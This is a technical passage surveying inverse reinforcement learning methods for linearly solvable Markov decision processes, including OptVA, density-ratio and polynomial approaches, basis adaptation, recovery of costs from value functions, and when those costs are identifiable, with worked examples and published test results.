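In the earlier two-state example, the expert leaves with probability 0.816, compared with 0.5 under the passive dynamics. For staying, the log-ratio is log(0.184/0.5) = −1. The current and next states are the same, so their values cancel and q = 1. For leaving, the log-ratio is 0.49. The terminal state has value zero, so v − q = 0.49 and v = 1.49. These match the true cost and value.

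With continuous states, an observer can estimate the log-ratio by training a classifier on two sets of transitions, one from the expert and one from the passive dynamics. If the sets are equally large and have the same distribution of starting states, a transition with a log-ratio of log 2 is twice as likely to come from the expert's set as from the passive one. If the distributions of starting states differ, a second classifier has to correct for the difference.

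*Inverse reinforcement learning using Dynamic Policy Programming* (Uchibe and Doya, 2014) introduces a version for recorded actions, which compares the expert's policy with a baseline policy. The patent describes the version for state transitions, which first estimates the log-ratio and then fits v and q to it by regularised least squares. *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression* (Uchibe, 2017) combines the two steps by building the classifier from the value and reward functions. With fixed bases for v and q, the log-ratio is linear in all the weights, so this classifier's loss is convex.

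An observer who knows the passive dynamics can generate the second set by drawing one passive next state for every starting state in the expert's data, which gives both sets the same distribution of starting states. Uchibe did something similar in video games, taking a random action from each state the human players had visited. One draw per transition would be useless in the Monte Carlo version of OptVA, because log Ĝ would be −v at the sampled state, and the loss would be linear in v with no minimum. The classifier can use the same draws because it learns from all the transitions together, without estimating a separate integral for each starting state.

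In the patent's tests on a simulated pendulum, with 300 transitions in each set, all four versions of the ratio method recovered the cost more accurately than two versions of OptV in every setting. OptV was at a disadvantage because it normally assumes known passive dynamics but here had to estimate them from the 300 passive transitions. It also used Metropolis–Hastings for the integral, so the results don't show which of the two disadvantages mattered more.

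*Forward and Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based on Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (Uchibe, 2016) found that OptV did especially badly with few samples. In a navigation task with a real robot, OptV, which again had to estimate the dynamics from data, failed to recover a useful cost from 100 guided runs, whereas the ratio methods gave low costs to states near the goal. These experiments support the ratio method when the dynamics are unknown, but are less informative about problems where a good simulator exists.

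The ratio method fits v and q as separate functions. With limited data they may not satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, in which case the fitted transition probabilities do not add up to one. The method also needs the expert's transitions to overlap with the passive ones. If they don't, a classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, and the estimated log-ratios grow without limit unless a penalty limits them. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) replaces the fixed baseline with the learner's own policy, which should come to resemble the expert's as training proceeds. But this requires the forward learning that OptV avoids.

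### Nakano's linear system

Nakano replaces the likelihood with the suboptimality gap, which for any candidate cost is the expert's expected total cost minus the lowest possible expected total cost. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the expert's behaviour is optimal for that cost.

Computing the lowest possible total cost normally requires solving the forward problem. Nakano instead starts from a candidate value function v and uses the continuous-time Bellman equation to find the matching cost function. The lowest possible total cost is then the average of v over the starting positions.

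The method applies to a particle that moves only by control and noise, dx = u dt + σ dω, where the control costs ½‖u‖² per unit of time. Values in these units are σ² times those of the LMDP, and the optimal control is u = −∇v. The gap is half the squared difference between the candidate and true slopes of v, averaged over the expert's positions and integrated over time. The true slope is unknown, but Itô's formula, the chain rule for noisy processes, lets us write the terms that contain it using the recorded positions.

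With v = Σ wⱼfⱼ, the gap is a quadratic function of the weights,

½ wᵀBw + Aᵀw + constant

For bases that do not change with time, the entries are

Bⱼₖ = time integral of the average of ∇fⱼ·∇fₖ

Aⱼ = average of fⱼ at the end − average of fⱼ at the start − (σ²/2) × time integral of the average of Δfⱼ

where Δfⱼ is the sum of the second derivatives. The best weights solve the linear system Bw = −A.

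For example, suppose a particle moves along a line with σ = 1, and its positions have a stable distribution with a mean square of 0.25. With the single basis function x²/2, the averages at the start and end cancel. Per unit of time, B = 0.25 and A = −0.5, so w = 2. The fitted value function is x², and the control is −2x. A particle with this control and noise has a mean squared position of 0.25, which matches the original distribution.

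When there is no passive drift and B(x) is the identity matrix, substituting the small-step expansion of log G into OptVA's loss gives Nakano's quadratic function divided by σ². OptVA needs the distribution of the next state after a step of length h, whereas Nakano's method needs only averages over positions, which can still be estimated well from widely spaced observations.

The method assumes that σ is known and that the drift is the gradient of some function. If the drift also has a rotating part, the fit recovers only the gradient part. For a fixed set of bases, Nakano proves that the error in the weights has two components. The first shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of independent trajectories. The second comes from approximating the time integrals. With the trapezoidal rule, this second component is proportional to the square of the longest interval between observations,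 and it disappears if the distribution of positions does not change over time.

With the growing set of splines described earlier, the error bound shrinks more slowly, roughly as N to the power −3/14, so halving the bound takes about 25 times as many trajectories. Errors in the recorded positions add a bias that more data cannot remove.

In the main test, simulated particles moved between two wells on a line, and Nakano fitted 21 Gaussians to their positions. The comparison method fitted the same Gaussians by maximum likelihood, treating the drift as constant between observations.

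| Trajectories | Interval between observations | Error of the linear system | Error of maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.0089 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0007 | 0.0013 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0083 | 0.0335 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0322 |

At the long interval, using a hundred times as much data barely reduced the likelihood method's error, because most of that error came from the constant-drift approximation. A simpler method, which takes the logarithm of the estimated density of positions, also avoided this problem. Its error was 0.0014 for 10,000 trajectories at the long interval when its smoothing was tuned using the true answer. For particles with a stable distribution, much of the benefit therefore comes from using positions instead of transitions. Nakano's method also handles changing distributions. In a test with a time-varying drift, its relative error stayed between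 3.6% and 4.3% at all three observation intervals.

Nakano also applied the method to 1,725 GPS positions of an African buffalo, recorded at intervals from three minutes to five days. The estimate had a rank correlation of 0.60 with an estimate based on the density of positions, compared with 0.40 for maximum likelihood. The buffalo's true function is unknown, so this shows that the method can run on irregular data but not that the estimate is correct.

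None of these tests involved a pendulum or a robot, where gravity acts even without control and noise affects only the velocities. The small-step expansion suggests that a known passive drift would add only a linear term to the criterion, so solving a linear system would still give the solution. Collisions would remain a problem, as they were for Todorov's derivative method.

Nakano chooses the centres and widths of the Gaussians in advance. In principle, an outer search could adjust them, as OptVA does, and solving the linear system would refit the weights very quickly at each step. But if a Gaussian shrinks onto a single recorded position, its second derivative there grows without limit and drives the criterion towards minus infinity, even with a fixed penalty on the weights. Any adaptive version would therefore need a lower limit on the widths.

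## Local optima, starting points and limited data

Even with exact integrals, OptVA's search over basis shapes can settle on a poor fit. The gradient for each basis function depends almost entirely on the data in its own region, so the search can miss a much better position elsewhere.

Suppose an expert makes 100 moves from each of two states. Under the passive dynamics, the first state leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second leads to 10 or 11 with equal probability. The expert goes to 0 in 70 of the moves from the first state and to 10 in 90 of the moves from the second. The observer fits a single unnormalised Gaussian bump of standard deviation 0.5, with a small penalty on its weight. The bump can lower the loss by 8.2 near 0 and by 36.8 near 10, but it has practically no effect around 5, so a search that starts near 0 stays there. A second bump helps only if it starts near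 the other pair of states.

### Stranded, duplicated and shrunken bases

In OptVA, the effect of a basis function's shape on the value of a state is proportional to its share of that state. With normalised Gaussians of standard deviation 0.5 centred at 0, 1 and 6, the third basis function has a share of only about 10⁻¹³ at state 2, and less below it. If the expert neither entered nor could have entered any state above 2, the gradient for this function's shape is practically zero and the search leaves the shape unchanged. The data do not determine its weight either, so the penalty sets the weight close to zero, which is the average of all the weights. States around 6 then get an average value that nothing in the demonstrations supports.

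Two bases that start with identical shape parameters can also stay identical during the search. With a penalty on the weights, the inner fit gives them equal weights, so their gradients are equal and the search moves them together. While they are identical, a model with ten bases can represent only the functions that nine could. Rounding errors may eventually separate them, but this can take many steps.

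A basis function can also shrink onto a single recorded next state. The penalty (ε/2)‖w‖² limits the depth of the resulting spike but does not prevent it. A very narrow spike of depth W lowers the loss for one transition by W and adds εW²/2 to the penalty. The best depth is therefore 1/ε, which lowers the penalised loss by 1/(2ε). With ε = 0.1, the spike is 10 deep and lowers the penalised loss by 5. A real preference that improves the fit by 0.01 per transition gains 120 over 12,000 transitions, but only 2 over 200, so spikes do the most harm in small datasets. The search can still get stuck on them in large datasets, because a basis function that covers only one data point gets almost no gradient from the others.

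Penalising the squared distance of each θᵢ from their average makes more sense than setting a lower limit on the widths, because adding the same vector to every θᵢ changes all the widths without changing the value function. A spike needs a much larger quadratic coefficient than its neighbours, so this penalty grows quickly as the spike narrows. The state variables should first be on comparable scales, since the entries of θᵢ otherwise have very different sizes.

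### Starting from the expert's states

Dvijotham and Todorov rely on good starting positions. They reason that an optimal controller often visits good states, and that the value function needs the most detail there. OptVA therefore places its initial centres by K-means clustering of the data. K-means assigns each recorded state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. For the 200 next states in the example above, two centres end up at 0.3 and 10.1, close enough to the right positions for gradient steps to reach them.

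OptVA sets the initial shape of each Gaussian by computing the covariance of the nearest other centres and multiplying it by a constant. If a centre at the origin has neighbours at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), their variances are 2 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. The Gaussian is therefore twice as wide in the first direction, where its neighbours are twice as far away. With n state variables, the method needs at least n + 1 neighbours, because the covariance of fewer points is singular. A robot arm with 12 state variables would need 13 neighbours, more than the ten bases in the metronome test.

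Dvijotham and Todorov do not give the number of neighbours or the constant, but the constant matters. If two normalised Gaussians have centres a distance d apart and the same standard deviation d, each has a share of only 62% at its own centre, so they are nearly duplicates. With a standard deviation of d/2, the share is 88%. With d/4, it is 99.97%, and the shape gradient almost vanishes except near the border between them.

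K-means has its own local minima, and its result depends on the units of the state variables. It also places centres more densely where there are more data. With many centres in two dimensions, the density of centres is roughly proportional to the square root of the data density, so a region that the expert visits 100 times as often per unit area gets about ten times as many centres per unit area.

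The states an expert visits most often may not be the ones where the value function needs the most detail. An expert controlling a walking robot may spend nearly all its time in a steady stride, where the value hardly changes, and almost none recovering from a stumble, where it changes rapidly. K-means would put most of the centres among the steady-stride states. The choice of starting states has a similar effect, since an expert who always starts in one corner leaves many data points there whether or not it prefers that corner.

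### Is adaptation easier with demonstrations?

According to Dvijotham and Todorov, adapting bases is much easier in the inverse problem than in the forward problem, although the two are about equally hard for an LMDP when the bases are fixed. A forward solver needs good resolution in the states the optimal controller visits, but those states are unknown until the problem is solved. In the inverse problem, the demonstrations show them from the start.

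The forward method in Zhong and Todorov's *Aggregation Methods for Lineary-solvable Markov Decision Process* has no demonstrations, so it uses simulations to choose where to place its Gaussian clusters. It solves the LMDP with a few clusters, simulates the resulting controller, adds clusters at simulated states that are far enough from the existing ones, and repeats. The forward problem therefore has to be solved again in every round. On a task in which a car has to park on a hill, the method had 78 clusters after 14 rounds, and its solution was consistent with one computed on a grid of 151 by 151 states. Zhong and Todorov set the covariances by a rule based on distances between clusters because they expected gradient descent on so many parameters to be slow.

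Some forward problems also come with data. *Basis Function Adaptation in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2003) adapts basis functions while estimating the value of a fixed policy. Running that policy shows which states it visits, much as demonstrations do. The advantage that Dvijotham and Todorov describe therefore comes from having a good policy to observe, which is usual in inverse problems but also possible in forward ones.

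OptVA has another advantage that they do not mention. Its inner and outer searches minimise the same loss, so the derivative of the weights with respect to the shapes drops out of the gradient. Yu and Bertsekas, in *Basis Function Adaptation Methods for Cost Approximation in MDP*, extended the approach of Menache and colleagues to a wider range of objectives. A method such as temporal-difference learning, which compares predictions at successive states, computes the weights for each setting of the shapes. These weights generally do not minimise the objective used to tune the shapes, so their derivative stays in the gradient and the program has to compute or estimate it.

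A forward solver can work without gradients. *Policy Search with Cross-Entropy Optimization of Basis Functions* (Buşoniu, Ernst and colleagues, 2009) searched for the positions, shapes and assigned actions of the basis functions that represent a policy. The cross-entropy method draws many random candidates, keeps the best and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them. It reliably found good policies with few basis functions, but took a lot of computation because each candidate policy had to run from a representative set of starting states. A similar search in OptVA would take less computation per candidate, because OptVA can score each one from the recorded transitions.

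These comparisons support Dvijotham and Todorov's claim about the starting point, although nobody in these papers timed the forward and inverse versions on the same task. They also show that an observer with a fixed set of recordings is at a disadvantage, because it cannot simulate extra states where it needs more detail, as a forward solver can. Forward placement has also worked in larger problems than OptVA's. Zhong and Todorov used 399 clusters to control seven masses on springs, a problem with 14 state variables, and most of the simulated trajectories converged to the intended oscillation. However, the task was unusually simple because the masses affected each other only through the cost.

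### The metronome test

The main evidence for OptVA's adaptation comes from Dvijotham and Todorov's metronome task. With 12,000 transitions, ten adapted bases gave a much closer estimate of the true value function than a lookup table or the same bases at their K-means positions. The cost depends only on the pendulum's velocity. It is small at a speed of 2.5 in either direction and rises along an S-shaped curve away from those two velocities.

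Overfitting helps explain the table's failure. By a standard approximation, fitting a model with k free parameters to N transitions by maximum likelihood raises its expected loss on new data by about k/(2N) per transition. For ten adapted bases, with 63 effective parameters, this is 0.003. For a table with 4,900 cells it would be about 0.2 if the data reached every cell, though the approximation is rough when so many cells have few visits. In this test, an expert torque of 1 changes the next-state distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.05. Overfitting a table can therefore add more loss than learning the effect of that torque would remove.

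Dvijotham and Todorov plot two errors: the KL divergence between the true and fitted desirability functions, and the logarithm of the fitted controller's average cost. One plot shows these errors against the number of search iterations, and another against the number of transitions. The curves were scaled and shifted to fit on the same axes, so they show improvement but not whether the final controller cost 1% or 50% more than the optimal one.

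The experiment has no runs from random starting positions, so it does not show how much K-means contributed or how often the search gets stuck. The pendulum has only two state variables, and ten well-placed bumps can cover most of the region it visits. In higher dimensions, the number of shape parameters and the amount of empty space grow, so success on the pendulum is weak evidence that the search would work there.

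### Smoothing a lookup table

With so few state variables, there is a simpler way to deal with limited data. The smoothness penalty that Yamaguchi and colleagues added to OptV's lookup table is

λ Σ Σ [ v(s) − v(s') ]²

where the sums run over every state s and its neighbouring cells s'. Since the loss remains convex, the starting point makes no difference to the result. A row of two cells that the data say nothing about, between cells with values 0 and 3, gets the values 1 and 2.

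The penalty also shrinks real differences. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 moves from A go to B and 20 go to C. If B and C are neighbouring cells and λ = 1, the fitted difference in value falls from 1.39 to 1.13, and the predicted frequency of B falls from 80% to 75.5%. The penalty is more useful if all 100 moves go to B, because the unpenalised fit then has no finite solution, while the penalised fit gives a difference of 2.29.

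Yamaguchi and colleagues chose λ by ninefold cross-validation. They divided the recorded series into nine equal parts, fitted the values to eight and computed the likelihood of the ninth. They repeated this for each part and picked the λ with the highest average log-likelihood. Smoothing reduced the error by 88.1% on artificial data generated from an LMDP with known passive dynamics, so this figure measures its benefit when the model is right.

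In the worm experiments, the passive model drew the next temperature from a Gaussian centred at T + dTΔt, where T is the current temperature, dT is its rate of change and Δt is the time between observations. It drew the next rate of change from a Gaussian centred at dT. Choosing the widths of the two Gaussians by cross-validation requires the full likelihood, including the log p(x'|x) term that OptV normally drops.

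The researchers grew worms at 20°C and tracked them for an hour on plates with three different temperature ranges. The fitted desirability of fed worms had two patterns. In the first, which the researchers call directed migration, cold worms preferred warming and warm worms preferred cooling, with a stronger preference the further they were from 20°C. In the second, isothermal migration, worms preferred to stay at a constant temperature, whatever it was. Starved worms showed only the second pattern. To check that the fed worms' patterns were not due to chance, the researchers fitted 1,000 shuffled temperature series with the same autocorrelation. Both patterns were stronger in the real data (p < 0.001).

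The fit did not explain the worms' sharp turns. They make long runs with occasional abrupt turns, so runs supply far more transitions and dominate the likelihood. More smoothing cannot fix this, and K-means would have the same problem, since it places few centres where there are few data. An observer interested in rare behaviour may have to collect more data on it or fit it separately.

A single λ also applies the same smoothing everywhere. If the value function has a sharp edge in one place and is nearly flat elsewhere, a λ large enough to remove noise from the flat part will blur the edge. OptVA can use a narrow basis function at the edge and broad ones elsewhere, if the search finds that arrangement.

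### Larger polynomial bases in a convex problem

An observer can use a large fixed set of bases, such as all polynomials up to some degree, instead of moving a few, and raise the degree as needed. Two recent papers by the same team do this for ordinary MDPs with discounted costs. The designer supplies the dynamics and a list of cost features, and the demonstrations must include actions. The unknowns are the weights of the cost features and the coefficients of a polynomial value function V.

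The method uses the excess cost of an action, which is

cost(x, a) + α × expected V(x') − V(x)

In the last period of the shop example, where an empty shelf has value 1.3, the excess cost is 0.2 for ordering nothing, 0 for ordering one unit and 1.8 for ordering two. With the correct cost and value functions, the excess cost is zero for optimal actions and never negative. In *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) look for cost and value functions that keep the excess cost non-negative everywhere and make its average over the recorded actions as small as possible. They also require the integral of the excess cost over all states and actions to be at least 1, which excludes a cost function that is zero everywhere.

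Checking that a polynomial is non-negative everywhere is hard in general. Wang and colleagues instead build the excess cost from sums of squared polynomials, some multiplied by factors that are non-negative within the allowed range of states and actions. This guarantees that the excess cost is non-negative within that range and makes the whole problem convex.

The 2025 paper proves that the estimator is consistent. As the polynomial degrees and the number of demonstrations grow, the expert's excess cost under the fitted functions approaches zero. The fitted cost also approaches the true cost if only one cost, up to scale, explains the behaviour. OptVA has no comparable guarantee, because its search may stop at a local minimum however much data is available.

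In a pendulum test, the error in the cost weights levelled off at about 100 samples. The error was around 5% when the value function had degree 4 and the excess cost degree 6, and around 2% when they had degrees 8 and 10. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the polynomials, which means that more data alone would not remove it. The method worked even though the pendulum was deterministic, which violated one of the theorem's assumptions.

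They also tested the fitted cost with an inaccurate model. The demonstrations came from pendulums with gravity and motor effects 5% stronger than the model assumed, plus some noise, and with starting angles between −2 and 2. From a starting angle of 3, a controller that planned with the fitted cost did better than a cloned policy. One would hope for this advantage from recovering a cost, but the published comparison shows only one starting state.

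*Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems under noisy observations* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) extends the method to deterministic systems and to recordings with measurement errors. The objective depends on the data only through averages of powers and products of the states and actions. If the errors have a known distribution, the program can correct these averages. For example, independent errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 raise the mean square of a state by 0.01, which the program subtracts. It also uses the known dynamics to improve the estimates. OptVA treats every recorded state as exact.

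On a temperature-control task with one state variable, the mean error in the normalised cost weights fell to about 0.02 with 512 trajectories at all three noise levels. Higher-degree polynomials gave lower errors with large datasets but made little difference with small ones. This is probably because they require averages of higher powers, which depend heavily on a few extreme observations.

The two consistency theorems take their limits in different orders. The 2025 theorem raises the polynomial degrees first and the amount of data last, while the 2026 theorem starts with the data. Neither gives a rate for increasing both together, so an observer with 500 trajectories still has to find a suitable degree by experiment.

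Dimension is the main obstacle. An excess-cost polynomial of degree 10 has 286 coefficients for a pendulum with two state variables and one torque, 8,008 for a two-joint arm with four state variables and two torques, and about 13 million for a six-joint arm. Wang and colleagues list higher-dimensional systems as future work.

### Choosing an approach and its size

| Approach | Can the fit get stuck? | What the observer supplies | State variables in the tests |
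|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Gaussians (OptVA) | Yes | Passive dynamics and number of bases | 2 |
| Smoothed lookup table | No | Passive dynamics, grid and λ | 1 or 2 |
| Fixed polynomials | No | Dynamics, actions, cost features and degrees | 1 or 2 |

For an LMDP with one or two state variables, a smoothed table is the natural first choice. Fitting it is a convex problem that needs only one smoothing parameter and requires no assumption about the number of valleys in the value function. Polynomials suit an observer who has recorded actions and can list plausible cost features, especially if the measurements are noisy. The case for OptVA is strongest with four or more state variables, although it has no published tests on problems of that size, because a grid becomes too large and the states that matter may occupy a small part of the space.

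OptVA users must still choose the number of bases. With two state variables, going from 10 to 20 bases raises the number of effective parameters from 63 to 133. By the k/(2N) approximation, the extra bases are worthwhile with 12,000 transitions only if they improve the best possible fit by at least 0.003 per transition. With 1,200 transitions, the threshold rises to 0.03. The approximation assumes that the search finds the best fit and that no bases are redundant, so it is only a guide to how many bases to try.

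A more reliable method is to hold out part of the data and fit, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 bases to the rest. For each number of bases, the observer can run the search from several K-means starts and keep the fit with the lowest training loss. The observer can then compare these fits on the held-out transitions. If adding bases lowers the training loss but raises the held-out loss, the extra bases are fitting noise. A high loss on both suggests too few bases or a poor local minimum, and more starts can help distinguish the two.

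The held-out data should consist of whole trajectories, because neighbouring transitions within a trajectory are too similar for a fair test. Small differences in held-out loss can be due to chance. If the difference in loss between two fits has a standard deviation of 0.3 per transition, then 2,400 independent held-out transitions give a standard error of 0.006, and correlated ones give a larger error. When two losses are this close, the smaller basis is usually the better choice, since it has fewer functions that can be fitted badly.

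Held-out demonstrations test the value function only in states the expert visits. A controller built from it may drift into other states, where a stranded basis function or an extrapolated value can cause bad actions without having affected the held-out score. If a simulator is available, the observer should therefore also run the controller from disturbed starting states and check whether it returns to the region the demonstrations cover.

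## Recovering the reward from a fitted value function

An observer who wants to know what the expert is trying to achieve needs the cost as well as the value function. In an LMDP, a formula connects the two. Taking logarithms in the linear Bellman equation λz(x) = exp(−q(x))G[z](x) and rearranging gives

q(x) = v(x) + log G[exp(−v)](x) − log λ

In a first-exit problem, λ = 1 and −log G[exp(−v)](x) is the expected cost after the current state x, including the control cost of moving to the next state. Subtracting this term from v(x) leaves the cost of being in x.

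OptV's likelihood determines v only up to a constant, but the constant does not matter. Adding c to every value multiplies exp(−v) by exp(−c), so log G[exp(−v)] falls by c and cancels the increase in v. In an average-cost problem, the data do not determine λ either. Raising every cost by the same amount raises the average cost, −log λ, but does not change behaviour, so an observer can set the lowest cost to zero. With a discount factor α, OptV returns u = αv, and the formula becomes q = u/α + log G[exp(−u)]. Adding c to u then raises every cost by c(1 − α)/α, which does not change behaviour either.

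The LMDP requires non-negative costs, but the fit does not enforce this. In a first-exit problem, the observer cannot fix a negative cost by adding a constant, because that would penalise the agent for every step before it exits. A clearly negative cost in such a problem suggests too little data or a wrong model.

### Costs are not linear in the weights

If a value function is linear in its weights, the cost recovered from it is nonlinear in them. Suppose v = wf, where the feature f is 1 in states A and C and 0 in state B, and the passive dynamics lead from A to B or C with equal probability. In a first-exit problem, the cost of A is then w + log(½ + ½exp(−w)). This is 0.62 for w = 1 and 1.43 for w = 2, so doubling the weight more than doubles the cost.

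An observer may still want the cost q as a weighted sum of meaningful features such as speed or energy. Dvijotham and Todorov suggest first fitting v with whatever bases suit it, then computing q from the formula at many states, and finally fitting the cost features to those values by linear regression. The regression also reduces the effect of local errors in q, which can be large, because a few broad features cannot fit them closely.

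### The continuous formula and its second derivatives

For the controlled diffusion dx = a dt + B(u dt + σ dω), the continuous-time Bellman equation is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation. Over a short time, the average change in v has one part from motion along its slope and another from noise acting on its curvature. With Σ = σ²BBᵀ, the equation is

c = min over u of [ q + ‖u‖²/(2σ²) + (a + Bu)·∇v + ½ tr(Σ∇²v) ]

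where c is the lowest average cost per unit of time, or zero in a first-exit problem. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −σ²Bᵀ∇v. With this control, the control cost is ½∇vᵀΣ∇v and the term Bu·∇v is −∇vᵀΣ∇v. Substituting both and solving for q gives

q = c − a·∇v + ½∇vᵀΣ∇v − ½ tr(Σ∇²v)

The particle from Nakano's method can be used to check the formula. It had no passive drift and unit noise, and its fitted value function was x², so the formula gives q = c + 2x² − 1. If the lowest state cost is zero, then c = 1 and q = 2x². The particle's mean squared position was 0.25, so the state cost averages 0.5. The cost of the control −2x also averages 0.5, so the total is 1, which equals c as it should.

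A fitted value function can give an excellent controller but a very inaccurate cost function, because the last term of the formula contains second derivatives, which amplify small errors. Suppose the noise is 1 and the fitted v contains a spurious ripple, 0.01 sin(20x). The ripple's second derivative is −4 sin(20x), so it adds an error of 2 sin(20x) to the recovered cost, 200 times as large as the ripple in v. But it changes the control by at most 0.2, which raises the average cost by only about 0.01 per unit of time.

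A longer time step reduces the amplification. When v is otherwise nearly flat, the discrete formula multiplies a small ripple sin(kx) by (1 − exp(−k²h/2))/h, which approaches k²/2 as h shrinks but never exceeds 1/h. With h = 0.1, as in the pendulum experiments, the ripple in the cost is 0.1 instead of 2. But the data would not rule out the ripple in v, because at this time step it changes the expected log-likelihood of 12,000 transitions by only about 0.3.

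Narrow bases can cause large errors in the recovered cost for the same reason. A spurious Gaussian valley of depth W and standard deviation s in the value function lowers the continuous-time cost at its centre by W/(2s²). With a depth of 0.1, this is 0.2 for s = 0.5 and 5 for s = 0.1. An observer who wants the cost should therefore use wider bases, or penalise rough value functions more strongly, than one who only wants a controller. Dvijotham and Todorov did not report how accurately OptVA recovered q. The density-ratio methods avoid the problem by fitting q as a separate function.

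Other inverse methods are similarly sensitive. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, discuss the popular shortcut of choosing the cost weights that least violate the optimality conditions at the recorded movement. With this shortcut, even a very small amount of noise can produce completely different weights. Their method instead considers only movements that satisfy those conditions exactly for some weights, and finds the one closest to the recording. In a simulated reaching task with a two-joint arm, this method withstood very large amounts of noise.

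### When is the cost unique?

Dvijotham and Todorov claim that in an LMDP the policy determines the cost and value functions uniquely. In most other problems it does not, even when the expert's randomness reveals how strongly it prefers one action to another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analyse entropy-regularised problems, in which the agent receives a reward r(x,a) plus a bonus for choosing its actions randomly. With value function V (here higher is better) and a bonus of β times the entropy, the optimal policy satisfies

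r(x,a) = β log π(a|x) + V(x) − α × expected V(x')

They prove that an observer who knows π can put any function V into this equation and obtain a reward for which π is optimal. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknowns. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, which leaves n free numbers, one value per state.

For example, suppose an expert in state A goes to B or C equally often, and the task ends one step later. With α = 0.9 and β = 1, the expert may be indifferent to everything. Alternatively, the reward for being in B may be 1 higher than for being in C, while the reward for moving to B is 0.9 lower than for moving to C. Both reward functions produce the same behaviour.

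An LMDP avoids this because the observer already knows most of the reward. Expanding the KL divergence shows that an LMDP is an entropy-regularised problem with β = 1 in which a move from x to x' earns a reward of log p(x'|x) − q(x). If the passive dynamics p are known, the only unknown is q(x), which is the same for every move out of x, so an unknown penalty on the move to B cannot cancel out a preference for B.

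Even so, the passive dynamics have to connect the states in the right way. Cao and colleagues study rewards that do not depend on the action, and call two states linked if both can follow the same state, or if a chain of such pairs joins them. If the agent has enough different actions, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. An LMDP agent chooses next-state probabilities freely, so it has enough actions, but its states may not be linked. For example, a walker who must step left or right along a ring of alternating black and white squares never has a choice between colours, so lowering the reward by 1 on black squares and raising it by 1 on white ones does not change the walker's behaviour.

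The pendulum has this problem too, because states with different angles are never linked. Adding a function g(angle) to v leaves the policy unchanged, as explained earlier, but changes the cost by −velocity × g'(angle). If g is the angle itself, the change is −velocity, so the expert gains by swinging one way and loses the same amount by swinging back. An observer of the metronome could not detect this change even if told that the cost depends only on velocity. The uniqueness claim therefore needs more than a known p. For mechanical systems whose motors affect only velocities, choosing between the possible costs requires something else, such as a symmetry assumption or a limited set of cost features.

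### Mistakes in the passive dynamics

The observer's model of p may also be wrong. Suppose a spring pulls a particle towards the origin with a drift of −x, the noise is 1, and the expert exerts no control because it likes all positions equally. An observer who assumes that the passive drift is zero attributes the pull to control. The control is −v'(x), so the fit gives v = x²/2, and the HJB formula gives a cost of x²/2 plus a constant. The observer wrongly concludes that the expert prefers the origin.

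More data would not correct this, because the wrong model predicts every transition just as well as the right one does. If the expert does have preferences, the recovered cost is the true q plus x²/2. A controller built from the fit also pushes towards the origin with a force that the real spring already supplies.

Fitting v absorbs any error in p that is equivalent to multiplying the probability of each next state x' by some factor m(x') and rescaling. The fitted value function is then v + log m. In one dimension, this covers any drift missing from p. In higher dimensions, a circulating force, such as a swirling current, is not the gradient of any function, so v cannot fully absorb it and the observer can detect the remaining misfit.

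Repeating the experiment in a second environment can reveal the error in the spring example. If the observer adds a known, constant push of 1 to the right, the recovered cost becomes q + x²/2 − x, up to a constant. The recovered cost should be the same in both environments, so the difference shows that the model is wrong.

Yamaguchi and colleagues calculated the worms' rewards from the fitted values and the assumed passive dynamics. As a check, they used the fitted model to simulate worms starting at 15, 20 and 25°C, and the simulated population gathered around the temperature at which the real worms had grown up. The simulation used the same passive dynamics as the fit, so it tested the values and dynamics together and could not show whether a given tendency came from the worms' inertia or their preferences.

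OptV also assumes that the control cost is the KL divergence. If the expert's true control cost is twice the KL divergence, OptV returns half the true values and costs, which is only a change of units. A penalty of a different shape causes a more serious error. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the conditions for identifying a reward are the same for a wide class of smooth penalties, but that the recovered reward depends on which penalty is assumed. The results do not cover an expert who always takes the best action, since its behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much.

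### Narrowing the set of rewards

Without known passive dynamics, the observer needs another way to choose among the rewards that explain a policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule that weights each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it. This rule selects a single reward, but not necessarily the expert's. The assumption that rewards do not depend on the action is more informative because it can be tested against the data. It requires one value function to satisfy an equation for every state and action, and no such function exists for most policies.

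Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks with a deadline and rewards that may change over time. This makes the ambiguity worse, since a different value function is possible at every time step. They narrow the set of possible rewards with one of two priors. The sparsity prior assumes that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each interval until no constant reward can explain the policy, and then starts a new one. They prove that this finds the fewest possible changes.

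The sparsity prior helps because an expert whose reward is constant over time still changes its behaviour as the deadline approaches, and these changes separate immediate from future rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that these changes identify such a reward up to an additive constant if the final reward is known and the actions and paths are sufficiently varied.

Under the rank prior, the rewards at every time are linear combinations of a few unknown features, so a matrix whose columns each hold the rewards at one time has low rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a convex problem.

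Both priors were tested in a five-by-five grid world with 50 time steps. The sparsity method found all five changes in the reward when given either the exact policy or 8 million recorded trajectories. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1. Few real experts could supply this much data, though the method's errors favoured simpler explanations.

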